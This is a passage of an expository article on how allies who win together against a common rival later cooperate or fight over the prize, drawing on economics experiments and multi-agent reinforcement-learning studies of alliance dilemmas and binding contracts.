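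An earlier manuscript of the paper reports sessions with 240 people in 2010, in which Ke and colleagues found neither effect. Former allies and strangers each spent between 170 and 180 tokens in the later rounds, far more than the 112.5 that theory predicts. Only 24 people took part as strangers, so this comparison could easily have missed a difference. Expecting a fight also made no clear difference to the allies' joint effort.

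Whether having been allies makes people fight harder is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that it makes them gentler. In the earlier version, however, about 38 percent of former allies said they had tried to keep their spending low so that both would earn more, compared with 17 percent of strangers. These allies were anonymous and changed partners every round, so they had little chance to become loyal. The experiments are weaker evidence about people who have spent weeks or years facing a danger together.

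### Choosing between peace and a fight

In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) let allies choose whether to fight each other, whereas the researchers in the previous experiment had decided this in advance. They had 282 people play 24 rounds of a similar game, again with changing partners. After a victory, each ally voted either to split the 450 tokens equally or to fight over them. If the votes differed, there was a 90 percent chance of a fight. Someone who cared only about money should always have voted to split, because each ally got 225 tokens from a split and an average of 112.5 from a fight.

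In one version, a peaceful split gave one ally 70 percent and the other 30 percent. The smaller share was assigned at random, but only after the victory. Even that share, 135 tokens, was worth more than a fight. In two other versions, the allies had to declare before meeting their opponent whether they intended to split or fight, though they could change their minds. Only the researchers saw these declarations in one version, while all the players saw them in the other.

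| Version | Votes to fight | Victories followed by a fight |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 13.6% | 24.0% |
| 70/30 split | 32.6% | 54.5% |
| Equal split, private declarations | 16.8% | 27.5% |
| Equal split, public declarations | 14.4% | 25.4% |

Most alliances with an equal split ended peacefully. When former allies fought, they each spent an average of 165 tokens on it and were left with about 60, less than half of even the smaller peaceful share.

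People due to receive 30 percent were about 20 percentage points more likely to vote for a fight than people offered an equal split. They gave up money by doing so, perhaps because they minded getting less than a partner who was no stronger than they were. Allies seem to have expected this conflict. Before anyone knew who would get the smaller share, they each spent about 17 tokens less against their opponent than they did when the split was equal, when they spent about 54.

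When allies declared their intentions publicly, 89 percent said they would split the prize, but fights over it were as common as without declarations. Publicly announcing an intention to fight did have an effect, leading the other ally to spend about 31 tokens less against the opponent.

Free-riding during the challenge was also linked to conflict afterwards. A player who had spent 50 tokens more than their ally was about 5 percentage points more likely to vote for a fight, and former allies fought harder when their contributions had been more unequal. Ke and colleagues suggest that the larger contributors may have felt entitled to the prize, wanted to punish their partner or hoped to recover what they had spent. The researchers didn't assign these differences at random, so the differences may not have caused the conflict.

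Alliances that people join voluntarily may be especially unequal. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) found that weakly motivated players have a reason to join an alliance and free-ride, while strongly motivated ones prefer to stand alone. They also found some evidence that people try harder in an alliance they formed themselves, which would partly offset the problem.

### When everyone knows the end is coming

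The Munich students had no future cooperation with their allies to protect. Companies that expect to win more lawsuits together might avoid fighting over the first award, but only if they don't know which award will be the last.

Suppose both companies know they will win 100 together exactly ten times. After the tenth win they have no further cooperation to lose, so each spends 25 on fighting for the money, whatever happened before. Holding back after the ninth win can't prevent that fight, so they have no reason to hold back after the ninth win either. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to the eighth win and so on back to the first.

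When the end is uncertain, companies can't reason backward from a final award, because no award is certain to be the last. A company that attacks a peaceful partner gets nearly 100 instead of 50, a gain of about 50. If the partner responds by fighting over every later award, the attacker gets 25 each time instead of 50. Attacking is therefore profitable only if the company expects fewer than two further awards, which means that the chance of another award after each one is below two thirds. Above that level, permanent peace is an equilibrium, but so is permanent fighting, so peace is possible but not guaranteed.

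A series of challenges can help for the same reason, as long as the participants don't know which challenge is the last. The language-model agents based on Qwen3-235B knew in advance which round of the collective-risk game would be the last, and nearly all of them stopped contributing in that round.

Even a known end needn't ruin cooperation from the start. Backward induction requires each company to be sure the other will reason the same way. If a company thinks its partner might keep the peace until someone attacks, it may do better to wait until near the end to attack. In a stag hunt, a known end needn't do any damage, because hunters who trust each other have no reason to switch to hare on the last day.

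A long future can also make fighting more attractive if the winner can get rid of the loser for good. Ke and colleagues cite an experiment by McBride and Skaperdas (2009) in which two players could end all future conflict by defeating the other. The players were more likely to fight as the future became more important. So a company that could bankrupt its partner might fight now to avoid sharing later awards.

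### Alliances among learning agents

Artificial agents can fail to form an alliance even when two of them would gain by uniting against a third. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, trained agents on a game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each. On each turn, a player must either give one of its chips to another player or throw one away. The player with the most chips at the end wins a payoff of 1, and players who tie share it.

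If all three players throw away all their chips, they tie and get a third each. If two players exchange chips, they get half each and the third gets nothing. But a player does even better by accepting a chip and giving none back. The player with the last turn has no reason to give, so by backward induction everyone throws their chips away from the start.

Agents that learned independently reached the same result by trial and error. They soon stopped giving chips, and every game became a three-way tie. When the researchers replaced one agent with a program that copied another agent's moves, the copied agent learned to give chips, and the two shared the win. The agent could therefore learn to cooperate with a reliable partner, but the learning agents didn't become reliable partners for one another.

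The problem arises in games other than Gifting. Hughes and colleagues also randomly generated 1,000 simple three-player games in which one player's gain was always someone else's loss. In 54 percent of them, one player could put the other two in a social dilemma by sticking to a fixed strategy.

These experiments test whether alliances form but not whether they last, because the game ends when the third player loses. Researchers could test whether learning agents turn on their allies by adding the second stage from the Munich experiments, in which the two winners compete for the prize.

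### Keeping the peace afterwards

The Max Planck Society advises allies to agree on how to divide the winnings before the conflict starts. This should also strengthen the joint effort, because a win is worth more to allies who won't have to fight over it. But allies in the 70/30 version knew the division beforehand and often rejected it, so both sides must be willing to accept the agreement, or someone must be able to enforce it.

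*Fight Alone or Together?* (Ke, 2013) tested a division of the prize that nobody could reject. In an experiment with 216 people in Munich, some of the victorious allies shared the prize in proportion to what each had spent, which removes both the later fight and the incentive to free-ride. These allies spent significantly less than people who competed separately for the same prize, which saved them money because people usually overspend in such contests. When a lottery instead gave the whole prize to one of the two allies, with chances in proportion to spending, allies spent about as much as separate competitors. Proportional division is hard to use outside a laboratory because the allies have to be able to measure each other's contributions.

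Binding agreements have worked for simple learning agents. Hughes and colleagues let agents in the game Gifting propose contracts that named a partner, the move the agent wanted from that partner and the move it promised in return. If two proposals matched, the game forced both agents to carry them out. When two agents could make contracts and a third couldn't, the two regularly shared the win.

In another version, agents could break a contract, but lost 1 point, as much as the whole prize, if they didn't keep their promise within six steps. This was harder to learn because untrained agents break promises at random, so they soon find that signing leads to punishment and stop making offers. The researchers had to push agents to propose contracts during training. The agents eventually learned to exchange chips, but gave fewer than when breaking a contract was impossible.

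The contrast with the students' empty promises suggests that enforcement matters, although the two experiments differ in almost every other way. But contracts didn't end the rivalry. When all three agents could sign contracts, they competed to be in the winning pair, and the one left out got nothing. Rival companies would also need a court or some other outsider to enforce a contract between their agents.

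Allies may also stay at peace because they still need each other. The calculation about future awards supports this, but none of the Munich experiments tested it. The evidence from people outside the laboratory is indirect. The Iraqi Christians from mixed football teams who were still training with Muslims six months later may have done so because they needed teammates or because they had come to like them.

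A lasting common identity could keep allies cooperating after they no longer need each other, if it makes each of them value the other's gains. Gaertner and colleagues found that merging small groups of students reduced favouritism, but they measured this straight after the joint task, and the students had no prize to fight over. A better test would be to merge two groups, let them win something valuable together, and then give each group the chance to take it all.
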